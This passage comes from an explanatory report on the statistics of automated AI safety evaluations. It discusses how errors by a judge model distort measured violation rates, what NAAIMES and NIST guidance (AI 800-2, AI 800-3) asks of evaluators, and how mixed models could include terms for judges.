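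The difference is large enough to invalidate a correction. If another team used the same judge on a model that breaks its policy 1% of the time, it would expect a measured violation rate of 4.6% based on the rates as reported, but 14% based on the conventional rates. The reported rates are shares of all answers, so they depend on the proportion of violations in the validation sample and cannot be applied to a test with a different proportion.

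### What official guidance asks for

Governments have begun to issue guidance on such checks. NAAIMES, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises independent evaluators on automatically graded tests. The guidance recommends validating automated judges against human judgements on a representative sample and checking them for bias and calibration. It suggests that evaluators also consider several judges or scoring rubrics, measures of agreement, and prediction-powered inference. It says they should keep the judge's logs and report results with standard errors or intervals.

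The guidance does not specify whether those intervals should include judge or rater error, so whether they do depends on which of its suggestions an evaluator follows. Prediction-powered inference measures the judge's errors against human labels and accounts for them in the interval. Reporting an agreement coefficient beside an ordinary interval also follows the guidance, but that interval omits the judge's bias.

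NAAIMES also doesn't specify a size for the representative sample. In a sample of 300 answers with a true violation rate of 1%, evaluators would expect three violations, and the estimated false-unsafe rate of a judge like the one in the examples would have a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. Evaluators could use a sample of that size to identify a bad judge, but it is too small to correct a score of 1% or 2%. The guidance recommends using the same graders and criteria for every model to keep results comparable, but one judge can still have different error rates for different models, as the reference-system example shows.

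Safety scores like AILuminate's are mostly outside the document's scope. It deals largely with tests of what models can do, and excludes tests of refusal and of how likely models are to behave in a certain way. Its advice on validating judges applies equally well to the excluded tests. A false-unsafe rate of 2% would be a minor flaw in a capability test, where a model may be right half the time.

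The network drew on earlier work by NIST, the US standards institute. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of AI 800-2, which sets out voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST invited comments until the end of March and specifically asked which important practices were missing. The network was still citing this first draft in July.

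NIST's AI 800-3 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all questions of the same kind. It recommends that evaluators state which they are estimating, adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. An ordinary standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, because it includes error from sampling questions, and a benchmark's questions are fixed. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on one measure and not on the other. OpenAI's practice of resampling a model's attempts at fixed problems, described earlier, gives an interval for benchmark accuracy.

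Label errors make up a larger share of the total error when a score describes only the prompts tested than when it stands for all similar prompts. If a developer only wants to know how a model does on AILuminate's 12,000 prompts, the choice of prompts contributes no error, and the only remaining sources are the randomness of the model's answers and the mistakes in their labels.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. They tried this method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. NIST's summary, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, describes how the method splits the variation in results into differences between questions and a model's inconsistency when it answers the same question again. The summary names no component for raters or scoring errors. That is understandable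 because the benchmark questions have set answers, although an answer key can be wrong too. The results did cast some doubt on human labels, because on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the difficulty assigned by the question writers was only weakly related to the difficulty for the models. NIST notes that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the writers may have misjudged the difficulty.

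On a safety test, the same split would put a judge's mistakes in the wrong place. An acceptable answer that the judge flags on every run would look like the result of a difficult prompt. Random changes in the judge's verdict would look like inconsistency in the tested model, and a judge's general strictness would appear in neither part, because it shifts every score. The method can accommodate judges if evaluators add terms for them:

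log-odds of a flag = overall level + model + prompt + judge + prompt × judge

The Rasch model of the DICES raters has a similar form. With only one judge, evaluators cannot separate the judge's strictness from the overall level, or its reactions to particular prompts from the effects of the prompts themselves. To estimate the extra terms, they need several judges or raters to label the same answers.
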